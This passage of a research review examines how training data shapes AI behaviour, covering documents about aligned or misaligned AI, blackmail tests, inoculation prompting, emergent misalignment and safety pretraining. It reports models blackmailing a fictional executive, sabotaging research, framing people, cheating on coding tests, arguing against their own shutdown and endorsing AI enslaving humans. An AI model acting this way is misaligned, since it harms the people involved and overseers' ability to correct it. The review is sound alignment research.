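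In more realistic tests, the differences between the two models trained on text about AI behavior mostly disappeared. One set of tests used conversations, including real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers selected because they tended to provoke deception. The model trained on alignment documents was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. But the model trained on misalignment documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, with difficult questions in fields such as health and law.

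Both models also did at least as well as the model trained on neither set, and substantially better on the blackmail and well-being tests. OpenAI suggests that exposure to any discussion of alignment failures may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behavior more efficiently in later training. Højmark and colleagues offered a similar explanation when each of their two opposing sets of documents made an early version of o3 keep more promises.

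But the third model skipped the extra training instead of reading unrelated documents, so the improvement might come from something about the added stage other than the documents' content. The experiment also can't rule out OpenAI's own, less welcome suggestion that models that have read thousands of accounts of AI safety tests may simply be better at recognizing one.

In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests used coding problems with impossible requirements, so a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on alignment documents did best on tests of collusion between AI agents and of falsifying logs, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

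This is the most relevant evidence on whether the hypothesis matters for commercial models, because the study used a more capable model, reinforcement learning and tests of behavior. It weakens the case that training on text about misaligned AI makes a model act badly. The result is preliminary, though, and 340 million tokens may have been too few to have a lasting effect on a model of this size. By comparison, the late runs by Tice and colleagues used about 500 million on a model that was probably much smaller.

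### How easily later training overrides documents

The effects of the alignment documents and the misalignment documents may both fade because later training has a stronger influence on behavior. The ship-dispatching experiment by Baines and colleagues (September 2026) supports this explanation. In that experiment, just 164 profit-favoring examples out of 8,192 cut the model's rule-following from 90% to 13%, despite its training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter of rules.

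The effect was similar in the other direction. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the profitable option 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when 2% of the later examples favored the charter. If documents about bad motives are this easy to override, ordinary post-training could remove much of the harm from gloomy writing about AI.

The model that now chose profit could still recall the charter's rules, and it said about as often as before that it preferred to follow them, so talking to it would not have revealed the change. It had also begun to choose the charter's option less often as that option became more expensive, while the model trained only on examples where both motives agreed kept following the charter at every price the researchers tried.

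Documents are supposed to help most in situations that later training does not cover. To test this, the researchers put all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew in the documents but demonstrated only five in the later examples. They then measured how often each model followed the other two. Training on the documents raised the rate from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3.

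Some of that benefit came from documents that showed a dispatcher applying the two rules to a particular case. When the researchers replaced these with the same amount of text that only described the rules, the benefit shrank in both models. So for the lesson to carry over, a document may need to show an AI facing a specific temptation and acting well, as many of the documents by Tice and colleagues do. Unlike those documents, the charter documents deliberately avoided naming and rejecting the rival rule. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this made the charter documents less effective.

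In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and demonstrated only half of its unusual rules in later training. Models became less likely to follow the other half as that training went on. The result suggests that training on some rules can make models less likely to follow others, although the researchers trained only one model in most conditions and both of their settings are artificial.

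Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a similar weakness with a different value. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations. But the documents contained far more text about compassion than the conversations did. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions and responses.

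Tice and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of harmful choices hardly changed. However, this training was unrelated to AI behavior, whereas the damage in the dispatching experiment came from examples that directly contradicted the documents.

Finetuning on harmful advice did override the effect of the alignment documents. The researchers finetuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This is a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behavior spreads to other subjects. All four models became broadly misaligned. The model trained on the alignment documents and then on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the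 world.

### Filtering, adding good examples, or leaving the text alone

The best argument for filtering is that the filtered model still made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one after post-training, by 10 points on the matched questions and 13 on the held-out ones. Filtering at later stages of training also has some support. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) used an AI to predict, before training, what misbehavior the data would cause. Removing the examples it flagged from real post-training data usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. OpenAI's results followed the same pattern, so multiple-choice scores seem to be a poor guide to the rest of a model's behavior.

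Filtering also has drawbacks. A model trained on little text about AI may not learn how an AI should behave. Before post-training, the filtered model showed more signs of manipulative and callous traits on a personality test than the ordinary model did, apparently because its answers were closer to random. When the training data included alignment documents, filtering added little, lowering harmful choices after post-training from 12% to 11% on the matched questions and from 10% to 9% on the held-out ones.

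A much narrower filter could still be worthwhile. Tice and colleagues give the example of removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. The danger is that the model learns facts it can use, so adding stories about well-behaved AI would not remove that danger.

Adding good examples has the largest measured benefit, reducing harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and it doesn't require removing text from the web. It also seems practical, because adding the alignment documents late worked with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. General ability fell slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests.

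Tice and colleagues also tried adding cheerful fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked far less well than documents about high-stakes choices. The high-stakes documents closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their advantage. Anthropic has reported better results with its own positive stories, which the next section describes. In OpenAI's test, the alignment documents brought no consistent improvement outside the multiple-choice questions, so the 36-point drop is not a reliable forecast for a commercial model.

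The third option is to leave the text alone. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers critics who say that publishing scenarios about dangerous AI could help make those scenarios come true. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system works against its developers, and Tice and colleagues used it as a source for their test questions. One essay or scenario is a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, so withholding it would deprive human readers of the argument and barely change what models learn.

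OpenAI's test is the best evidence for this position, since training on even a concentrated set of misalignment documents did not make the model behave worse in conversations or as an agent. The model that did better after training on such documents throughout pretraining also supports this position, though it is a single unexplained run. Timing may still matter. In the study by Tice and colleagues, only the models trained on misalignment documents shortly before post-training ended up worse than the ordinary model, so a developer with a large collection of such text would do better to spread it through pretraining than to save it for the end.

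## Teaching a model why an action is wrong

The alignment documents that Tice and colleagues used showed an AI acting well and also explained why it rejected the alternative, so nobody could tell whether the explanations helped. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing this in Anthropic's work to stop its models from committing blackmail in fictional scenarios. They found that examples of an AI declining to misbehave had only a modest effect, while examples with more reasoning about ethics nearly eliminated the misbehavior. However, the two sets of examples differed in more than the amount of reasoning.

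### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests in which 16 models from several developers managed email for a fictional company. In the best-known version, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the company was dropping this goal, and that an executive named Kyle would replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the emails contained no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

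These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal, and they kept revising the prompts to make Claude models misbehave more often.

Adding three rules to the system prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a similar scenario about leaking confidential documents, the leak rate fell only from 96% to 75%. The rules gave no reasons, but the model had already been trained, so these results don't show what a prohibition without reasons would do in training data.

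### Where the behavior came from

Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email to carry out a task. Kutasov and colleagues think that, because of this gap, the model treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had another name. However, it still misbehaved quite often when the prompt clearly referred to Claude, so its safety training had only partly carried over even in that case.

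The researchers also tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They trained a base model, which had not been through post-training, on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chats. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations, yet the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained only on the chats. This shows that stories can change the behavior, but not that other stories caused the misbehavior originally. The comparison model was not trained on any extra documents in place of the stories, so the additional training itself may have helped.

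Another finding supports the idea of a gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the reinforcement learning chats. The tools were useless for the users' requests, but the model improved slightly faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

The main alternative explanation is that post-training itself taught the bad behavior, and the argument against it is weaker. In a smaller version of post-training, misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. But Kutasov and colleagues focused that run on alignment data, so it couldn't rule out harm from the much larger amount of training in skills such as coding.

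The pretraining explanation is plausible for Claude, but the cause of blackmail may differ between developers' models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studies blackmail in the same scenario in a Gemini model that had gone through supervised finetuning (training on example responses) but no reinforcement learning. It attributes many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to that finetuning.

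### Declining, with and without reasons

To fix the problem, Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests. In each, an AI had a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They collected responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

When collecting a second set of responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt. The most effective instructions were to consider the role of AI agents in the world, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 learned to respond that way without them.

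The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI declines the bad action (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| AI declines, with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| Larger set with more ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
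| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The AI declined the bad action in every example in the second, third and fourth rows, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the responses. The number of examples doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

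Even the first set contained some reasons. In one published excerpt, an AI that inspects boats considers sabotaging a rival system but declines because "that would compromise my integrity" and might create unpredictable risks. In a more thorough excerpt from the second set, the AI notes that changing performance data would falsify records, criticizes the unfair measure that created the temptation, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. The two sets therefore differ in how extensive the reasoning is, and the second AI also handles the situation better.

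The responses may also have carried traces of the model that wrote them. Dixit (2026) tested this possibility with Llama 3.3 70B in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. One training set contained records of AI agents at work, including harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's program. A second set contained the same records without the harmful steps, and a third contained records that Gemini had written without any harmful steps. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test runs. The rate rose to 24.9% after training on the first set, 24.6% after the second and 15.5% after the third. Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference, perhaps because the remaining steps still reflected the instruction to write a harmful agent.

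Anthropic's first set also came from a model that sometimes misbehaved when tempted, and the researchers had to filter out those cases. If the remaining responses reflected the same tendency, better instructions could have helped by changing the attitude of the model that wrote them throughout each response, and the stated reasons might be only part of that change. The analogy with Dixit's results can't fully explain Anthropic's, because training on his filtered records made the model worse, while training on Anthropic's filtered responses made it somewhat better.

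### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient training set, a user described a dilemma in which breaking rules or avoiding oversight would serve a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. None of the examples showed an AI facing a temptation.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%, set after an automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers are now exploiting the delay in getting approval. Claude declines to name a new limit. It explains why the engineers and managers should decide, asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests ways to speed up approval, such as agreeing in advance on responses to known attacks.

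Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the test-like scenarios did not improve results on a broader automated assessment, while the model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Training directly on a test can therefore produce a good score while the model still misbehaves elsewhere.

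The last step in writing the advice was essential. Claude first answered each user under an added instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely below the 22% without any of this training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

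This result complicates the case for teaching reasons. The answers that didn't work were also ethical advice from a model told to follow the constitution, so they presumably gave some reasons. The rewriting could have improved those reasons, the recommendations, the tone, or all three. The result is strong evidence that the quality of a response matters, but it doesn't show which aspect of quality matters.

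### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through synthetic documents such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on over 300 million tokens of these documents, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These models started from a much higher rate than Sonnet 4 did in the experiments above, so the 19% doesn't show that documents work less well than advice.

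The stories let the researchers describe an AI's reasons and inner life as well as its actions. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

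The benefits lasted through further training. The researchers used reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behavior on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already trained on the constitution documents. The versions that started better stayed ahead, both in avoiding bad behavior and in showing admirable behavior. But the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents encouraged. When OpenAI tested documents by Tice and colleagues, the further training was in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead, and the effects mostly faded. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

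Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. This is encouraging, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios, and later models could have been exposed to descriptions of the test during pretraining. The experiments described here avoided the second problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario.

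None of the reported experiments tested documents that show an AI behaving badly and condemn it. As a precaution, the researchers' instructions for writing the documents allowed criticism of the constitution but no examples of misaligned models, because a model "could learn that this is how they behave."

### How much the reasons matter

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of reasons on a much smaller scale. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 150 math problems with boxed final answers, then asked it questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy. The trained model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to these questions. When every training response began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

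But replacing that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still produced boxes 62.5% of the time. This seemingly irrelevant sentence produced more than half of the improvement, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Other neutral sentences had smaller effects. The sentence it replaced also states a rule without giving a reason, so the experiment is better evidence that stating a rule works than that explaining one does.

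Their test on animal welfare came closer to isolating the effect of reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote answers to everyday questions, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. It then wrote a second version that kept the recommendations but replaced concern for animals with practical considerations such as cost or cleanliness. Models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals when they answered new questions. But the scoring measured only how much concern a response expressed, so a model that had learned to mention suffering could score higher without changing its recommendations.

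A model may not need written explanations to learn good behavior that carries over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations covered only health, it still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating on code. The model learned from rewards for its own answers, with no explanations to imitate. However, the rewarded traits included being open about its reasoning, so it may have learned to give reasons.

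To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would need to compare versions of a response that keep the AI's action and the length the same. One version would show only the good action, another would add that the alternative is wrong, and a third would also explain why. Anthropic's experiments had no version that called the alternative wrong without explaining why. Studies of how people respond to refutations also rarely separate the effect of explaining why a claim is false from the effect of supplying the correct fact.

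Reasons can also strengthen bad behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy trained another small Qwen model on answers arguing that it should keep running, then tested it in 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement. The model defended itself most strongly when the training answers gave the most explicit reasons why its own survival mattered. In one scenario, where it worked as a university help desk assistant, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept arguing that the university should leave it running during an account migration.

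Those answers endorsed self-preservation, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of documents that give an AI's reasons for misbehaving without endorsing them, such as the cautionary textbook chapter on sandbagging.

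## Forbidding, permitting or tagging bad behavior in training

Before training on its tempting scenarios, Anthropic threw out the responses in which the AI misbehaved. Developers can't always do that, because they may have many programs that pass their tests by cheating and no easy way to separate them from the legitimate ones. In inoculation prompting, developers keep all the answers and change each prompt to request the cheating.

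### Asking for the cheat

A training example might ask for a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The prompt includes one test, which requires the function to return 7 when given 3 and 7. The answer in the training data always returns 7, so it passes the test but is otherwise useless. A model trained on many such examples learns to write programs like this one.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a sentence to the training prompt, for instance that the code "should only work on the provided test case," and train as usual on the unchanged answer. When they test the model, they remove the added sentence and ask only for a function. If the method has worked, the model writes one that actually compares the numbers.

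Wichers and colleagues explain this by how much the model has left to learn. A model that follows instructions will already cheat when a prompt requests it, so the example barely changes what it does when nobody asks. The same idea fits the toy model of insecure code, in which training changed little if the model already expected bad code after a warning. It also has a version in terms of character. Cheating in response to an honest request suggests a dishonest assistant, whereas cheating on request suggests only an obedient one. (Prebunking borrows the same medical metaphor, but it teaches people to recognize a trick.)

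The researchers tried the method in four settings, each with training answers that taught a useful skill along with a flaw.

| Model | Skill | Flaw in the training answers | Effect of requesting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing Python | Programs work only on the visible test | Two of four prompts produced a better programmer than the original model |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always score high | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
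| Gemma 2B | Finding common divisors | The assistant always agrees with the user | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | The replies are abusive | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

Irrelevant instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#," helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The exact wording can also matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in the Gemma model, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

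If the explanation is right, the prompts that work best in training should be those that already produce the flaw beforehand. In four of the five cases tested, the correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the flaw before training and how well it worked in training was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case is harder to explain, because none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 model cheat on programming problems before training, yet they still worked. That model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so early in training, after which the prompts' request to cheat could account for the cheating.

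Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." The model learned to capitalize its answers but picked up much less of the Spanish, about as if the prompt had asked for Spanish directly. The prompt doesn't mention Spanish, so the protection must have come from what the model had learned about Bob. A similar test with Alice, who answers in capitals, worked less well.

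The method requires developers to know what flaw they are worried about. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, its effect also seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when prompted to.

### Insecure code for a class

The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result about emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behavior to other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, which the training examples didn't label as insecure. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the work, the finetuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting for example that AI should enslave humans, while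 the original model gave none. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set of questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Because the answers were identical, the code can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing the code, so the answers don't imply malice.

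The classroom experiment is unusually clean evidence that the text around a bad example can change what a model learns from it. But in that experiment, the text was a request that the assistant fulfilled. A page that prints insecure code under "never do this" gives the code a different purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that a warning would protect a model equally well.

The protection is also less complete than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect may depend on the model, since the rate for GPT-4o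 was only 0.3%.

Inoculation prompts leave similar triggers behind. Tan and colleagues found that one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, presumably because the prompt described malice rather than faulty code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code version and found that harmless system prompts, such as one describing a direct and honest assistant, could bring back the broader misalignment.

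In one of their experiments, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have. A model trained on this data said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format those 90 examples used. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts mostly prevented this in nine of ten models, but including that sentence at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Similar sentences, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also raised the rate in some of the models, though less reliably. An instruction not to do something can evidently prompt a model to do it if the model has learned to react to the words more than to their meaning.

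Harmless training data can hide a problem in the same way. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training examples and ordinary conversations made up the rest, under 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt required answers formatted as Python strings. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions would conclude that the conversations had fixed the problem.

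### When training rewards a broken rule

Most developers would rather forbid cheating than request it. Telling a model not to cheat is sensible if training then rewards only honest work. But if the tests can't detect cheating, reinforcement learning will strengthen answers that break the rule.

A rough formula that Wichers and colleagues give in an appendix suggests how much harm this could do. In words, it is:

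later cheating = original cheating + k × (cheating that training rewards − cheating the training prompt already produces)

The first two quantities refer to ordinary prompts. The number k is the share of the change on the training prompt that carries over to ordinary ones. The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Before training, the model cheats 10% of the time on ordinary prompts, and training raises its cheating rate on the training prompt to 90%.

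| Training prompt | Cheating with that prompt before training | Later cheating on ordinary prompts, k = 1 | Later cheating on ordinary prompts, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests cheating | 80% | 20% | 15% |
| Says nothing about it | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Forbids cheating | 2% | 98% | 54% |

(The middle row doesn't depend on k, because the training prompt is an ordinary prompt.)

Forbidding comes out worse than requesting in both columns because training has to move the model much further from where it started. With these numbers, it is also worse than saying nothing only if k, the share of the change that carries over, is above 91%. Wichers and colleagues measured values of k close to 1 for traits such as playfulness and brevity in GPT-4.1 mini, with somewhat lower values for large changes. Their prompts requested a trait, so applying the formula to prohibitions is an extrapolation.

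The formula also leaves out what the model might learn about following instructions. A model that cheats with permission can still be obedient, but one rewarded for doing what the prompt forbade has practiced ignoring its instructions, and that habit could spread to situations that have nothing to do with tests. This seems to me the more worrying possibility, but the formula can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

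However, a prohibition can keep a model from learning to cheat. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so a model that obeys the rule nearly every time may never discover that cheating is rewarded. Jose and Stastny note that an inoculation prompt, by contrast, can speed up this discovery. A prohibition is therefore most useful while the model still obeys it and becomes most dangerous once the model starts being rewarded for breaking it.

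One method tries to combine the benefits of forbidding and permitting bad behavior. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues collect answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then train the model on those answers under prompts that permit it. The training examples therefore show good behavior where bad behavior was allowed, rather than bad behavior where it was forbidden.

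The instruction "Do not cheat" makes cheating a less likely answer, but "Never do this" on a documentation page makes bad code a more likely next line, because such pages show bad code after the warning. The bad code therefore doesn't break a prohibition in the way that cheating does. By the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, training on the page should do less damage than rewarding a model for cheating after telling it not to, even though both texts forbid the behavior.

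### Permission that comes from documents

Developers can't add an inoculation prompt to training that someone else carries out later. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could prepare a model in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and included hints in the prompts about how to cheat.

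After it learned to cheat, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models trained without them. This happened even though the documents seemed to have worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, including blackmail and framing a colleague, where higher is worse. Five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts, one of which said that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case," kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

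The documents alone made the model worse on the blackmail test, so some of the damage came before the reinforcement learning. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers left that test out.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because ordinary pretraining had presumably already linked reward hacking with bad AI, and 200 million tokens may be too few to undo that link. In a second experiment, they invented a link that the model didn't already have. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave such answers much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone.

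The documents may even have strengthened the old link. One opens with the famous case of an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and describes how the case once felt like a warning. A document that argues reward hacking is harmless has to mention the idea that it is harmful. An inoculation prompt partly avoids this problem because it is a short instruction about the task at hand and is present every time the model cheats.

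The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might do better. Whether inoculation prompts help is also unsettled. Golechha and colleagues, whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit in the models they trained.

### Marking the good and the bad

An older approach labels text during pretraining and reuses the labels when the model generates text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence of their training text for toxicity. They put a "good" marker before sentences that passed and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained a model to predict both the text and the markers. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

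The markers lowered the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Adding them only for the last half or last tenth of training worked less well. Removing the toxic documents was a strong alternative, and removal beat the markers for a different goal, tidy Python formatting. But models trained with the markers generally lost less ability. The models were tiny, with 124 million weights, and people could still have found prompts that provoked toxic text, since an automated search kept finding worse ones through all ten rounds.

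In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens. They scattered a single marker through text that their classifiers had flagged as unsafe, and never put it in safe text. When the model writes, a search program keeps several partial answers. At each step, it checks how likely the marker is to come next in each one, discards the half with the highest likelihood, and continues with the most probable of the rest. The user never has to see the marker.

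The researchers also changed the training text itself. After safety training, they finetuned each model on math problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
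| The same, with refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers and the search program | About 8% |

The rewritten text is similar to warning-framed data. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a mother explains to her child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. The rewriting kept the facts but replaced the original wording, so the model learned about the harm without predicting the harmful text. Replacing the wording probably matters as much as adding disapproval, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

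In Maini and colleagues' own figures, the rewritten text brought a reduction of 10.2 points, the refusals 8.5 and the moral lessons 5.1, although they credit the lessons with the largest gain. Their claim that markers belong in pretraining is better supported. A model trained on the markers only in finetuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times the rate of the model trained on them from the start.

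*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten text, refusals and markers first appeared. The search program worked best when these were present from the start. With ordinary text generation, the safest models immediately after pretraining were those trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. A model trained only on safe text throughout was again the least safe.

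Toxic text can be useful in training even when it isn't labeled. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-weight model Olmo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Adding more 4chan text made a model's writing more toxic but also made the model better at recognizing toxicity. The researchers then used labeled examples to find the patterns of internal activity that accompany toxic text, and steered the models away from those patterns as they wrote. Models trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained without it, but only with this steering and only up to a certain amount of 4chan text.

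### Steering by a label

Markers and warnings both accompany bad text, and a model can learn to associate either one with what follows. They differ in what happens when someone uses the model. Korbak and colleagues start every text with the "good" marker, which prompts the model for a kind of text it has practiced throughout training. Maini and colleagues watch for the "unsafe" marker and steer the model away from text that leads to it. Both systems use the learned association between label and content after training.

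A user who asks a chatbot for a database query supplies no label of either kind, so a warning in the training data protects that user only if the model separates warned cases from unwarned ones on its own. Inoculation prompting relies on the same separation, which is why its failures appear when a later prompt resembles the training prompt.

Ordinary warnings would also make poor markers. Their wording varies, much bad text has no warning, and warnings sometimes appear next to good advice. A marker that a program applies to nearly all the bad text and none of the good is far easier to learn and to act on.

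Still, a developer could use some warnings this way. After training on labeled insecure code, Enkhbayar's model wrote a warning in every output. A search program could abandon any answer likely to contain "DO NOT USE", provided the model had also learned to write secure code without the label. This protection would last only as long as the developer controlled how the model generates text. Anyone who could download the model could run it without the search program or, if it had been trained with markers like those of Korbak and colleagues, prompt it with the marker for bad text.

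## Which correction formats might carry over to training

In most correction experiments, a person reads each false claim once or a few times and then answers questions, whereas Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents for each claim. Repeating a warning usually helped people because it gave them another chance to remember that the claim was false. For a model, each extra document repeats the warning but also trains it further on the false text that follows.

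People can also work out what a correction implies while they read it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared this kind of learning with training. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through finetuning. Some of the facts described invented celebrities, always with the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the facts in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After finetuning, it was nearly always wrong, because it chose other names that had followed descriptions in its training data.

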